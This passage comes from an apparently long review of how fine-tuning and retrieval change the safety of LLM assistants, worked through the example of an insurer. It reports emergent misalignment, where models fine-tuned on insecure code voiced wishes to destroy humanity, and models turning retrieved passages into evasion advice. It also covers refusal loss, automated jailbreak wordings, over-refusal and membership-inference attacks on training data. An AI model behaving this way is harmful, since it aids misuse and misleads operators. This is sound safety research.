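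which is the distance the model had moved in that direction. In Qwen3 8B, trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, the drift first rose from 0 to 6 while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. The model apparently tolerated some movement before its refusals collapsed. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) instead blames disruption of a mechanism near the model's output that turns harmful requests into refusals, and argues that this can explain both the loss of safety and its recovery.

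### The National Research Council study

Operators usually keep the version of a model that does best on their own task, but many safety studies choose training settings without measuring task performance. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council tried to correct this in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026).

They trained four chat models, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B, on five harmless datasets. One was Alpaca, and the other four had answers that a program could check: school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions with worked reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice school science (ARC), and true-or-false questions about a passage (BoolQ). For each model and dataset, they tried four LoRA settings, with a rank of 16 or 64 and adapters on either two kinds of attention matrix or every layer. Each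 run made five passes through its data. This gave 80 runs and 400 saved models.

The team gave each saved model 1,840 unsafe requests from four collections. It mainly used Llama Guard 3 to assess whether the answers were harmful. For the Alpaca models, it also used the evaluator from SORRY-Bench, one of the four collections, to assess whether the model did what the user asked. The two assessments can differ because a model may respond to a dangerous question with safe general advice.

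Harm generally rose during the first two passes and fell later, while accuracy on the target task usually kept improving. On average, only the smallest model ended up more harmful than it began. The table shows the share of harmful answers for the most accurate LoRA model on each dataset.

| Model | Before training | GSM8K | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
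| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

The two high figures for ARC are misleading. Training on multiple-choice questions had taught the models to answer with a single letter, and they answered the unsafe requests the same way. Llama Guard classified many of these letters as unsafe, although answering "C" to a request for help with a crime provides no help. Similarly, a Llama model trained on true-or-false questions answered "FALSE" to a request for help with destroying evidence of a killing. These models had lost the ability to answer properly, which Llama Guard misclassified as a loss of safety.

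The insurer's sorting model would have the same problem, since it outputs only "claim", "complaint" or "renewal". Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting safety tests in the format of the trained task. They also recommend measuring perplexity, which is how improbable the answers are according to a second language model. If perplexity is very high, the answers may be nonsense and someone should read them.

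The results also depended on the choice of judge and questions when the answers were coherent. In the 1-billion-weight Llama model trained on Alpaca, the share of harmful answers fell between the first and fifth passes, while the share of requests it complied with rose overall. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on mathematics, its harm rate ended well below its starting level on the SORRY-Bench questions but above it on another collection, so a team that used only one set of questions could have reported either a fall or a rise.

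### What the newer results do to the earlier claims

The Canadian study weakens the general claim that fine-tuning on harmless data makes models unsafe. Qi and colleagues measured their main results after a single pass through the training data, which is about when harm peaked in the newer experiments. An operator who kept training until accuracy stopped improving might have released a safer model. However, *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* found most of the safety loss late in training, so more training isn't a dependable remedy.

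One-letter answers are unlikely to explain the 2023 results, because training on Alpaca and Dolly teaches models to write normal prose. Some of the safety losses in the newer study also look real. Llama 3.2 1B became more harmful after fine-tuning on each of the four tasks with checkable answers, and Llama 3.1 8B became more harmful after three of them, by 1.4 to 2.7 percentage points. Over 1,840 requests, an increase of 2.7 points is about 50 more harmful answers.

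The ordinary training data in *Safety Offset Learning* weakened safety behaviour even less. After training on 1,000 unmodified Alpaca examples, three small Llama and Qwen models had average harm scores between 1.00 and 1.13 on the main test, where 1 is a clear refusal. After training on 1,000 mathematics problems, a small Llama model answered 3% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase. These were short runs on small datasets, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues used 12,750 Alpaca examples.

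Yet *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially reduced safety in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the Canadian study, the share of harmful answers rose only from 5.1% to 6.9% for the most accurate Llama 3.1 8B model trained on the same mathematics problems. Researchers can therefore reach different conclusions from the same model and dataset, probably because they chose different training settings and safety tests.

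In the more careful recent tests, fine-tuning on harmless data seems to do limited lasting damage to the safety behaviour of small models. This is somewhat reassuring if the insurer trains on examples of polite answers, but less so if it trains on answers to questions that the base model refuses. The recent results on harmless data all come from models with 8 billion weights or fewer, so they may not hold for much larger commercial models.

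### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow set of flawed examples can cause a different kind of failure, called emergent misalignment, in which the model behaves harmfully in many unrelated situations, even when the user asks for nothing harmful.

Betley and colleagues first reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The training examples paired ordinary coding requests with flawed programs, such as ones that let an attacker into a database, and did not point out the flaws. The harmful answers included misogynistic remarks and statements about wanting to destroy humanity. According to Drake and Eberstadt, roughly 20% of GPT-4o's answers to the unrelated questions were harmful, compared with about 50% from the later GPT-4.1 and 4.7% from an open Qwen coding model.

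Drake and Eberstadt reused 6,000 of these insecure coding examples to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5 32B. Every run used the same starting weights and input format, and made one pass through the data. They also trained on safe answers to the same coding requests, and on matched sets of 7,049 good and bad answers to medical questions. The table shows the share of broadly harmful answers from the chat version of the model.

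| Training data | LoRA, rank 32 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Secure code | about 0.1% | about 0.2% |
| Bad medical advice | not tested | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | not tested | 1.0% |

To get these figures, the researchers collected 800 answers from each trained model to eight open-ended questions, none about code. Of 800 answers, 3.4% is about 27 and 0.3% is 2 or 3. A language model judged whether each answer was coherent and whether it was harmful. Its judgments matched GPT-4o's on 97.8% of 678 answers, and the researchers' on all 100 they checked.

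The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning on insecure code appeared in four training runs with different random seeds, which control the chance elements of training. The gap between training on insecure code and training on secure code was 3.3 percentage points for LoRA, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 6.3, and 0.2 points for full fine-tuning, with an interval that included zero. The medical results for the 32-billion-weight model come from one run each.

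The learning rate was 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. The researchers also tried full fine-tuning at three rates and for one to three passes, and harmful answers never exceeded 1.6% of coherent prose answers, so an unlucky setting probably doesn't explain the low figure for full fine-tuning. But Thinking Machines found that LoRA normally needs about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, and here it had half. The comparison therefore doesn't show what LoRA would do at its usual rate.

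Another possible explanation is that the fully fine-tuned models often answered in code, which left fewer prose answers that could be harmful. The researchers checked this on a coding version of the model, using prompts that led it to answer in prose about 90% of the time. Harmful answers still made up no more than 1.8% of the coherent prose answers, of which each test had only 114 to 129.

In the larger Qwen model, LoRA fine-tuning at higher ranks produced fewer harmful answers. The rate was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, with one run at each rank. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, so the pattern may be specific to the larger model.

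Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter (LoRA) has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate habit, so it strengthens a general harmful tendency already present in the model. They found a direction in the model's activations that distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones. LoRA moved the model towards this direction, while full fine-tuning moved it slightly away. When they added the direction to a related model that had not received the same training, 2.8% of its answers were harmful, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. This is evidence that the direction affects behaviour, but the capacity explanation remains tentative.

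The medical result shows that full fine-tuning is not a general safeguard. The researchers did not use LoRA to train on medical advice, so this experiment does not show which method would have been worse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 study of GPT-4o, also found broad harm after full fine-tuning on insecure code, which had almost no effect on Qwen.

For an insurer, the main danger is probably old call-centre transcripts in which staff gave careless or dishonest advice. Drake and Eberstadt also fully fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen on risky financial advice, once each, and on average 13.9% of the two models' answers to the unrelated questions were harmful. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the GPT-4o study found broad harm even when only about 25% of its health examples were incorrect, though with code it took about 75%. None of these experiments tested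 insurance advice, but someone who knows the policies should remove bad answers before training.

When flawed examples have to stay in the training data, stating their purpose may reduce harmful answers. Drake and Eberstadt used this technique, called inoculation, by adding text that described the insecure coding examples as a legitimate security exercise. In one LoRA run, harmful answers fell from 4.75% to zero. The share of the model's code that was insecure also fell, from about 28% to 10%, so inoculation may weaken the behaviour that the operator wanted to train.

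### Adapters that try to preserve refusals

SafeLoRA (Hsu et al., 2024) changes an adapter after training. It takes the difference between the weights of a safety-trained model and those of an earlier version trained only to predict text. This difference defines a "safety subspace", a set of directions that the method treats as important for safe behaviour.

For each adapted matrix, SafeLoRA projects the adapter's change onto this subspace. Suppose the subspace is the single direction (1, 0) and the adapter's change is (0.6, 0.8). The projection is (0.6, 0), and its cosine similarity to the original change is 0.6. If the operator sets a threshold of 0.5, SafeLoRA leaves the change alone. If the threshold is 0.7, it replaces the change with the projection, which removes the 0.8 component and anything it contributed to the target task.

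Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured accuracy on the target task and the share of harmful answers, which each cell in the table below gives in that order. For SafeLoRA, they picked one saved model for accuracy and another for safety. GSM8K and Science10k are the more useful tests here because the models fine-tuned on them had learned to write full answers.

| Task | Model | LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
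|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3.2 1B | 35.8% / 11.2% | 32.7% / 7.2% | 31.1% / 5.7% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5% / 6.9% | 67.8% / 3.2% | 49.7% / 2.5% |
| | Qwen3 4B | 72.8% / 8.5% | 79.1% / 6.9% | 78.1% / 6.6% |
| | Qwen3 8B | 76.8% / 7.0% | 81.6% / 5.9% | 71.0% / 5.1% |
| Science10k | Llama 3.2 1B | 55.4% / 10.8% | 47.4% / 8.3% | 46.3% / 6.0% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 74.1% / 3.6% | 69.9% / 6.7% | 67.7% / 3.3% |
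| | Qwen3 4B | 75.3% / 14.2% | 76.8% / 8.3% | 76.8% / 8.3% |
| | Qwen3 8B | 77.7% / 5.7% | 75.9% / 9.7% | 67.8% / 6.6% |

For Qwen3 4B, SafeLoRA improved both accuracy and safety on both tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, the most accurate SafeLoRA model more than halved the harmful answers and lost less than a point of accuracy. The safest version reduced the rate of harmful answers by another 0.7 points but was 18 points less accurate. On science questions, SafeLoRA made Qwen3 8B both less accurate and more harmful. The method doesn't always help, so an operator has to test it on its own model and task.

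SafeLoRA needs no extra training and no safety data, but it needs the weights of both the base model and the aligned model. Customers of a closed fine-tuning service usually can't obtain these weights.

SaLoRA, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2025, is designed to keep the model's internal responses to safety prompts the same during fine-tuning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not test it. They point out that the original studies of SaLoRA and SafeLoRA adapted different layers and used different training settings, harmful questions and judges, so the published figures are a poor basis for judging which method reduces accuracy more.

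Operators can also mix refusals into the training data. Qi and colleagues added 500 examples of refused harmful requests to the Alpaca dataset, which reduced the share of highly harmful answers from the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% before fine-tuning. Adding 1,000 examples instead gave a similar rate of 22.1%.

Other methods repair a model after training. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the direction associated with refusals from the original model into the fine-tuned model's weights. Another option is to add a separate refusal adapter, as Mou and colleagues did. On Qwen2.5 7B, their adapter lowered a mathematics score only from 71.2% to 70.2%. But they attached it to an ordinary chat model, so an insurer would still have to test whether it works alongside an adapter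 for tone, and whether the assistant starts refusing honest questions about burglary claims.

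## Safety behaviour when documents are retrieved

An insurer that doesn't change the model's weights avoids the side effects of fine-tuning, so it might expect to keep the base model's refusals. The usual argument is that the system must be safe if the developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests and the operator has checked the documents.

A safe model and harmless documents can still produce harmful answers when combined. The developer tests the model without the operator's documents, and the operator checks the documents without pairing them with customers' questions. For example, an insurer's document store might hold a guide for claims staff that lists common signs of a staged burglary. The guide is harmless by itself, and the model would refuse to help stage a burglary without it. With the guide retrieved, the model could produce a list of mistakes for a fraudster to avoid.

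Experiments since 2025 show that retrieval often does weaken refusals. How much depends heavily on the model and on what the passages contain.

### Eleven models with and without Wikipedia

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions covering 16 kinds of harm. Each model answered once without documents and once with the top five Wikipedia paragraphs from a keyword search, when it was told to use only those paragraphs. In a third setting, models were told they could also use their own knowledge. Llama Guard 2 classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

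Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions (about 17) without documents and 9.2% (about 514) with them. Its unsafe answers covered 7 of the 16 kinds of harm without documents and all 16 with them. Allowing the models to use their own knowledge as well as the documents made almost no difference.

Harmful passages could have caused the rise, so the researchers had two language models screen the retrieved passages. They counted a set of five passages as unsafe if both models flagged at least one of them, which happened for 5.3% of the questions. The table gives the share of unsafe answers with each kind of set. The last column gives accuracy on 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the passages.

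| Model | No passages | Safe passages | Unsafe passages | Accuracy on harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% | 65.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 73.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 70.8% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% | 63.6% |
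| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 66.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 42.5% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 63.6% |

For Llama 3 8B, the overall rate breaks down as

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

Unsafe passages made an unsafe answer about four times as likely, but they were so rare that they accounted for only 1.7 percentage points of the 9.2% rate of unsafe answers. Replacing every unsafe set of passages with a safe one would have lowered the rate only to about 7.9%.

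Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety barely changed with retrieval, so the loss of safety isn't inevitable. But GPT-4o, also a large commercial model, gave unsafe responses three times as often with safe passages as it did without any passages.

### How a harmless passage leads to a harmful answer

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that followed safe passages and noticed two behaviours. In one, the model repurposed harmless information. It turned a passage on how police use a technology into advice on evading it, and a passage on countering a false belief into material for promoting it.

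In the other, the model added harmful details from its own knowledge, despite an instruction to use only the documents. Models also depart from their documents on ordinary questions, but here the model added details it would have withheld if asked directly. Even Llama 3 8B did this, although it normally kept close to its documents. When given harmless questions with irrelevant passages, it answered only 0.3% correctly, compared with 28.8% for Phi-3 Medium.

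The researchers suspect that safety training doesn't carry over to summarising sources. Developers mostly train refusals on questions asked without documents. An instruction to answer from documents differs from those questions, and relevant passages may make the subject seem acceptable. Once the model starts to answer, it draws on whatever it learned in training to give a helpful response. This explanation fits both behaviours, but nobody has yet confirmed it by looking inside the models.

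Harmful answers tended to be more common with more passages, but using fewer is not a reliable fix because even a single passage could change a model's behaviour markedly.

### Reasons for caution about these figures

Gemma 7B looked safer with documents than without because it was bad at using them. It refused 22.2% of the harmless questions, often responding that the passages held no relevant information when they contained the answer. An operator who measured only harmful answers might have picked Gemma for its safety and then found that it couldn't reliably answer questions from documents.

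Automatic judges misread some answers from fine-tuned models, and they can make mistakes here too. The screening of passages is a bigger worry, because Llama Guard's developers trained it mainly on answers and a passage was excluded only if both models flagged it. The researchers checked a sample by hand and were satisfied, but some "safe" passages may still have contained part of a harmful answer. If so, the column for safe passages overstates the effect of harmless text.

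The experiment also changed the instruction along with the documents, so it can't fully separate their effects. All the passages came from Wikipedia, which is only loosely similar to an insurer's document store. Some categories of harm would need redefining for a specialist store. For example, answering a legal question isn't a safety failure in a system that searches legal statutes.

### A more controlled test on newer models

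Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, dealt with several of these problems by selecting the documents instead of retrieving them by search. They used a language model to help write harmful questions from Wikipedia articles, and put 346 of the questions to five open models. Each model answered with no documents, with an article that contained at least part of the harmful answer, with related articles that didn't contain it, and with unrelated articles on subjects such as gardening. The instruction was the same in all three conditions with documents.

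An answer counted as harmful if at least two of three automatic judges flagged it. All five models gave harmful answers most often when the article contained the answer. With related articles, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3 gave harmful answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Phi-4's rate stayed slightly above its low rate without documents, and Qwen2.5's was clearly higher than it had been without them. Every model was safest with unrelated articles, so long inputs alone cannot explain the increase in harmful answers.

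A separate measure tracked how often answers gave the specific information requested. The judges flagged fewer answers than this measure did, partly because some answers gave the information after a disclaimer.

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Related articles | Unrelated articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
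| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Qwen's figure hardly changed when it was given related articles, although the judges found many more harmful answers. It was probably giving harmful information that wasn't among the details the researchers had listed. It refused one question outright when it had no documents. Given related articles for the same question, it wrote that they didn't contain the answer, then listed steps anyway.

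These results narrow the earlier claim. Retrieval weakens safety a great deal when a passage contains what the user is asking for, but among these five models, only Qwen showed a clear effect from passages that were merely on the same subject. The newer study separates the two cases more strictly, because it used another model to check that none of the related articles could answer the question. Operators can take only limited reassurance from this, because the articles that did contain the answers were ordinary Wikipedia pages, which most people would have allowed into a document store.

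All five models answered 82% to 92% of harmless questions correctly when an article contained the answer, so none was safe merely because it was bad at answering questions, as the older Gemma had been. The models that did better on harmless questions tended to reveal less in response to harmful ones, but with only five models, that pattern could easily be chance.

In many of the refusals in the study, the model declined because the documents lacked the answer. Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted these separately from safety refusals and found that refusals for lack of information became more common as the documents became less relevant. The distinction matters because a model that declines only for lack of information may comply once the documents supply it.

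The judges often disagreed. Agreement between the three pairs was 0.66, 0.48 and 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected from chance. For questions about fraud and scams, Llama Guard flagged 14.8% of answers and WildGuard 16.2%, but ShieldGemma flagged only 0.2%. The four policies used with ShieldGemma cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material, but not fraud specifically.

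### Models that run their own searches

A search agent decides whether to search, and may search several times. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave five models access to Wikipedia or the web. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5 3B refused 96% without retrieval, 68% with Wikipedia and 55% with one of two web agents. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate fell from 96% to 85% with Wikipedia and to 89% with the same web agent.

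The answers also became less safe with retrieval. On a five-point safety scale, where 5 is best, GPT-4o mini's score fell only from 4.93 to 4.76 with Wikipedia, while Qwen's fell from 4.91 to 4.27. On 250 harmless requests, a Llama model scored about the same with and without web search.

Yu and colleagues also found that one retrieved document was enough to cause most of the loss of safety in a small Llama model, and that making the search more accurate didn't restore it. They conclude that retrieved text causes the loss regardless of its content, which goes too far given how safe the models in RAG-Safety-Bench were with articles about gardening. They also suggest, more plausibly, that instructions to search and summarise may make the model more likely to complete the task without checking whether it should.

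Two later studies used the same 919 harmful requests. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-OSS-20B to judge the answers, and *COMPASS* (Shen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o mini. The table shows the share of answers judged harmful. In plain retrieval, the system always searches for the user's exact words. The last column is for agents trained by reinforcement learning only to answer questions correctly.

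| Judge | Model | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | Search agent | Agent trained for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen2.5 3B | 29.8% | 50.9% | 39.8% | 51.4% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 16.2% | 44.3% | 29.1% | 32.4% |
| | Qwen2.5 14B | 10.5% | 21.7% | 11.8% | not tested |
| | Mistral-NeMo 8B | 5.9% | 9.9% | 12.7% | not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 7B | 24.7% | 47.6% | 37.3% | 44.4% |
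| | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2% | 31.9% | 16.4% | 49.1% |

The two judges' results for Qwen2.5 7B were quite different, but both rose by more than 20 points with plain retrieval. An agent usually did less harm than plain retrieval, probably because it could choose not to search. The 14-billion-parameter agent was hardly worse than the same model without retrieval.

Training an agent only for accuracy made it more harmful in every case in the table, but that result depends on the training algorithm. When Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with a different algorithm, the agent's harmfulness rate was 23.0%, below the untrained agent's 29.1%.

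An agent can also become less safe when it retrieves notes it saved on past tasks. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, a 2026 study, describes cases in which retrieving harmless notes turned a safe response into an unsafe one. The notes described how to carry out actions, and the agent followed them when it should have stopped.

### Attempted repairs

Adding a safety reminder to the instructions had mixed results in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. It raised the Qwen web agent's refusal rate from 55% to 77%, still well short of 96%. It raised GPT-4o mini's refusal rate from 89% to 94% when the model retrieved from the web, but lowered it from 85% to 76% when the model retrieved from Wikipedia.

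Filtering reduced harmful answers only modestly. When Shen and colleagues used a larger model to block unsafe search queries, the Qwen agent's rate of harmful answers fell from 37.3% to 32.2%. Removing unsafe documents instead lowered it to 34.1%. Both rates are above Qwen's 24.7% without retrieval, so much of the harm must have come from queries and documents that appeared safe.

Retraining worked best. Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on a mix of ordinary questions and harmful requests. They rewarded correct answers to the questions and safe, helpful answers to the requests, with an extra reward for safe search queries. The share of harmful answers fell to 2.2%, and the model answered trivia questions as accurately as the agent trained for accuracy alone. Shen and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, measured 18.7% for the same approach, so the size of the improvement is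 uncertain.

All of these repairs can also make a system too cautious. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, a 2025 paper, calls this over-refusal and provides harmless and harmful questions, each paired with a mix of harmless and harmful passages. For example, a system shouldn't refuse to tell a burgled customer how to prove a break-in just because the search also found a page about fraud.

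### Testing the assistant with its documents

The commercial models in these experiments all date from 2024, and the newer open ones are small. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left commercial models out because their questions would have broken the suppliers' terms of service. A narrower form of the effect has held up under better measurement, but its size in the leading models of 2026 is unknown, so an operator has to measure it on the system it plans to release.

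Attack tests on the model alone can mislead in the other direction. An and colleagues used a program to find wordings that made Llama 3 8B answer requests it had refused, and most of those wordings stopped working once the model had documents. Wordings found with documents in place worked better, but the added text also changed what the search returned, which made them somewhat less effective. Attackers can adapt to the complete system, so testers should attack it too.

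The insurer could collect 200 improper requests about claims and 200 honest questions on the same subjects, then put all 400 to the model without documents and again to the complete assistant, with its real instructions and live search. It should also supply some pages by hand, including the staff guide to staged burglaries, in case the search misses them during the test. Two automatic judges, at least one of which covers fraud, could sort the answers, and a person should read the ones they disagree on.

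The most useful cases are requests that the model refused without documents but answered with them. The insurer can use the saved passages to find where the harmful information in each answer came from. If it came from the staff guide, the insurer can remove the guide from the customers' search. If it came from the model's own knowledge, editing the document store won't remove it, and the insurer will need different instructions, further safety training or another model.

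## What a fine-tuned model reveals about its training data

A fine-tuned assistant can reveal records from its training data even if it refuses every improper request. Suppose an insurer fine-tunes its assistant on old burglary files, including one with a former customer's address and notes on her claim. Training leaves traces of these files in the model's weights, where the insurer can't set separate access permissions for each file.

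In published audits, full fine-tuning consistently leaves strong traces of the training data. LoRA leaves weaker traces in most of them, but the difference ranges from almost nothing to more than fiftyfold, depending on the model, the settings and the test.

### Exact reproduction, near reproduction and membership inference

Exact reproduction means that a model outputs part of a training text word for word. Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) tested for this with medical records in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*. They gave each model the beginning of a passage and checked whether the next 50 tokens it generated matched the original.

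Near reproduction changes the wording but keeps the private content. Suppose a file reads "Mrs Hall of 12 Mill Lane reported a burglary on 3 May". A model that writes "Burglars broke into Mrs Hall's home, 12 Mill Lane, in early May" passes a test for exact copying but still reveals her address. Bossy and colleagues counted a passage as nearly reproduced if it scored above 0.75 on BLEU, which measures shared runs of words on a scale from 0 to 1. This threshold would probably miss the sentence about Mrs Hall. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, used a plagiarism detector that also catches paraphrases and summaries.

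Membership inference reveals only whether a given text was in the training data, but that alone can be sensitive. If the insurer trained only on burglary claims, correctly guessing that Mrs Hall's claim was in the training data reveals that she claimed for a burglary.

Anyone who chats with the assistant might come across a passage reproduced from the training data. The strongest membership tests need more access, usually the probability the model gives to each token, and often the base model for comparison. *LoRA-Leak* (2025), a collection of fifteen membership tests for LoRA models, improves six of them by using the base model as a reference. A customer who sees only finished answers couldn't run such tests, but an employee with a copy of the model could, and so could anyone else if the insurer published its adapter.

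### Counting correct guesses and false alarms

A membership test gives each text a score, and the tester labels every text above some threshold as a member of the training set. The true-positive rate is the share of real members above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members above it. Researchers often fix the false-positive rate at 1% and report the true-positive rate, because average accuracy can be low even when the test identifies a few people's texts with near certainty.

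For example, a membership test with a 1% false-positive rate, run on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, wrongly labels 100 non-members as members. If its true-positive rate is 82.6%, it also correctly labels 8,260 members, so 98.8% of its "member" labels are correct. If its true-positive rate is 1.5%, it correctly labels 150 members, and 60% of its "member" labels are correct. Random guessing at the same false-positive rate would correctly label 100 members.

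Members are usually much rarer than this. If a share m of the candidates are members, the share of accusations that are correct is

(true-positive rate × m) / (true-positive rate × m + false-positive rate × (1 − m))

Suppose that only 100 of 10,000 candidates are members. The test with the 82.6% rate finds about 83 of them and makes 99 false alarms, so only 45% of the candidates it flags are members. The weaker test finds one or two members and makes the same 99 false alarms. Raising the threshold until the false-positive rate is 0.1% cuts the false alarms to about ten, so some audits also report results at this stricter rate.

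### The January 2026 audit

The 82.6% and 1.5% figures come from Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 128-token news passages and held out 10,000 similar passages. For each model, they compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at rank 16.

| Model | Training | Members found at 1% false positives | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
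|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | Full | 82.6% | 33.1% |
| | LoRA | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2-XL, 1.5 billion | Full | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| | LoRA | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | Full | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| | LoRA | 17.6% | 4.3% |

The test relies on a trace that training leaves in the model. A training step raises the probability of the actual next token, with a push proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. For a token at 95%, 1 − p is 0.05, and for one at 5%, it is 0.95. Training therefore acts most strongly on words that the model predicts poorly. In an insurance file, these are likely to be names, sums of money and house numbers.

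The test measures this push at tokens where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong. In a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 trained on encyclopedia text, the correct token had moved up the model's ranking at 69% of these positions in members and 52% in non-members. The difference at any one token is small, but a passage of 128 tokens contains many such positions.

The ratio of exposure with full fine-tuning to exposure with LoRA falls from 55 on GPT-2 to 13 on GPT-2-XL and about 6 on Llama 2, partly because full fine-tuning was already close to 100% and had little room to rise. The gap was about 81 percentage points for both the smallest and the largest model. Exposure with LoRA rose from barely better than guessing to more than one member in six. An organisation that chose LoRA because of the GPT-2 result would therefore expect far more protection than it would get on a 7-billion-weight model, and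 many commercial models are larger still.

Three models are too few to predict what happens at larger sizes, and the training text seems to matter at least as much as model size. On another news collection, the test found 46.7% of members in Llama 2 trained with LoRA, compared with 39.4% in a fully fine-tuned GPT-2. On medical abstracts, it found 46.4% in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model but only 6.5% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, both trained with LoRA.

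The comparison also has a problem. Ilić and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.0001, for both methods wherever they list the settings for both. LoRA usually needs a much higher rate, so these LoRA models may simply have learned less from the passages.

### Reproduction, model size and repeated text

Wang and Li fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2 on scientific papers, generated 1,000 texts from each trained model and looked for copying. They also repeated some papers up to 20 times while keeping the total amount of training data the same.

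With full fine-tuning, copying increased with model size and the number of repetitions. At 20 repetitions, the detector flagged more than half of the smallest model's outputs as paraphrases of training papers. With LoRA, it flagged almost nothing at any size or number of repetitions. In a looser test on medical dialogues, fewer than 5 outputs from LoRA-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B had a similarity above 0.8 to any training text. Wang and Li consider two texts closely aligned above that level.

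LoRA looks nearly safe in these results, but the models generated text freely instead of continuing a particular record. A model that rarely produces Mrs Hall's file unprompted might still complete it for someone who enters its opening words.

To measure that risk, Bossy and colleagues added medical records from a collection covering 296 patients to ordinary medical training questions, and repeated 30% of the records ten times. Their main experiments used federated learning, in which several organisations train copies of one model on their own data and combine the weights without sharing the data. Three simulated organisations each held a different set of questions and some of the records.

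LoRA reduced memorisation by up to a factor of ten. The reduction was much smaller for Mistral 7B than for Llama 2 7B, although the two models are the same size. Accuracy on medical exams was similar with full fine-tuning and LoRA, at 51.1% and 49.3% respectively for Llama 2 and 60.2% and 60.8% for Mistral. The researchers chose the learning rate separately for each model, which makes this a fairer comparison than the January 2026 audit.

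Repetition and larger models did increase memorisation with LoRA in this study. Bossy and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 models are too small to show the effect. They also trained a 70-billion-weight Llama model with all the data in one place. On legal texts, its near-reproduction score (1 means it nearly reproduced every test passage) was 0.55 after full fine-tuning and 0.17 after LoRA. On financial texts, the scores were 0.55 and 0.50, so LoRA made little difference, though the researchers think poorly chosen settings may have affected these runs.

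### Why adapters leak less

An adapter might protect training data because it has fewer trained weights to store the data in, because it learns less, or because it overfits less (overfitting is learning the particular examples beyond what helps with new ones). The best evidence on the effect of the number of trained weights comes from Bossy and colleagues, who trained Llama 3.2 3B at six adapter ranks. The last row of the table is a full fine-tuning run from another experiment in the same study.

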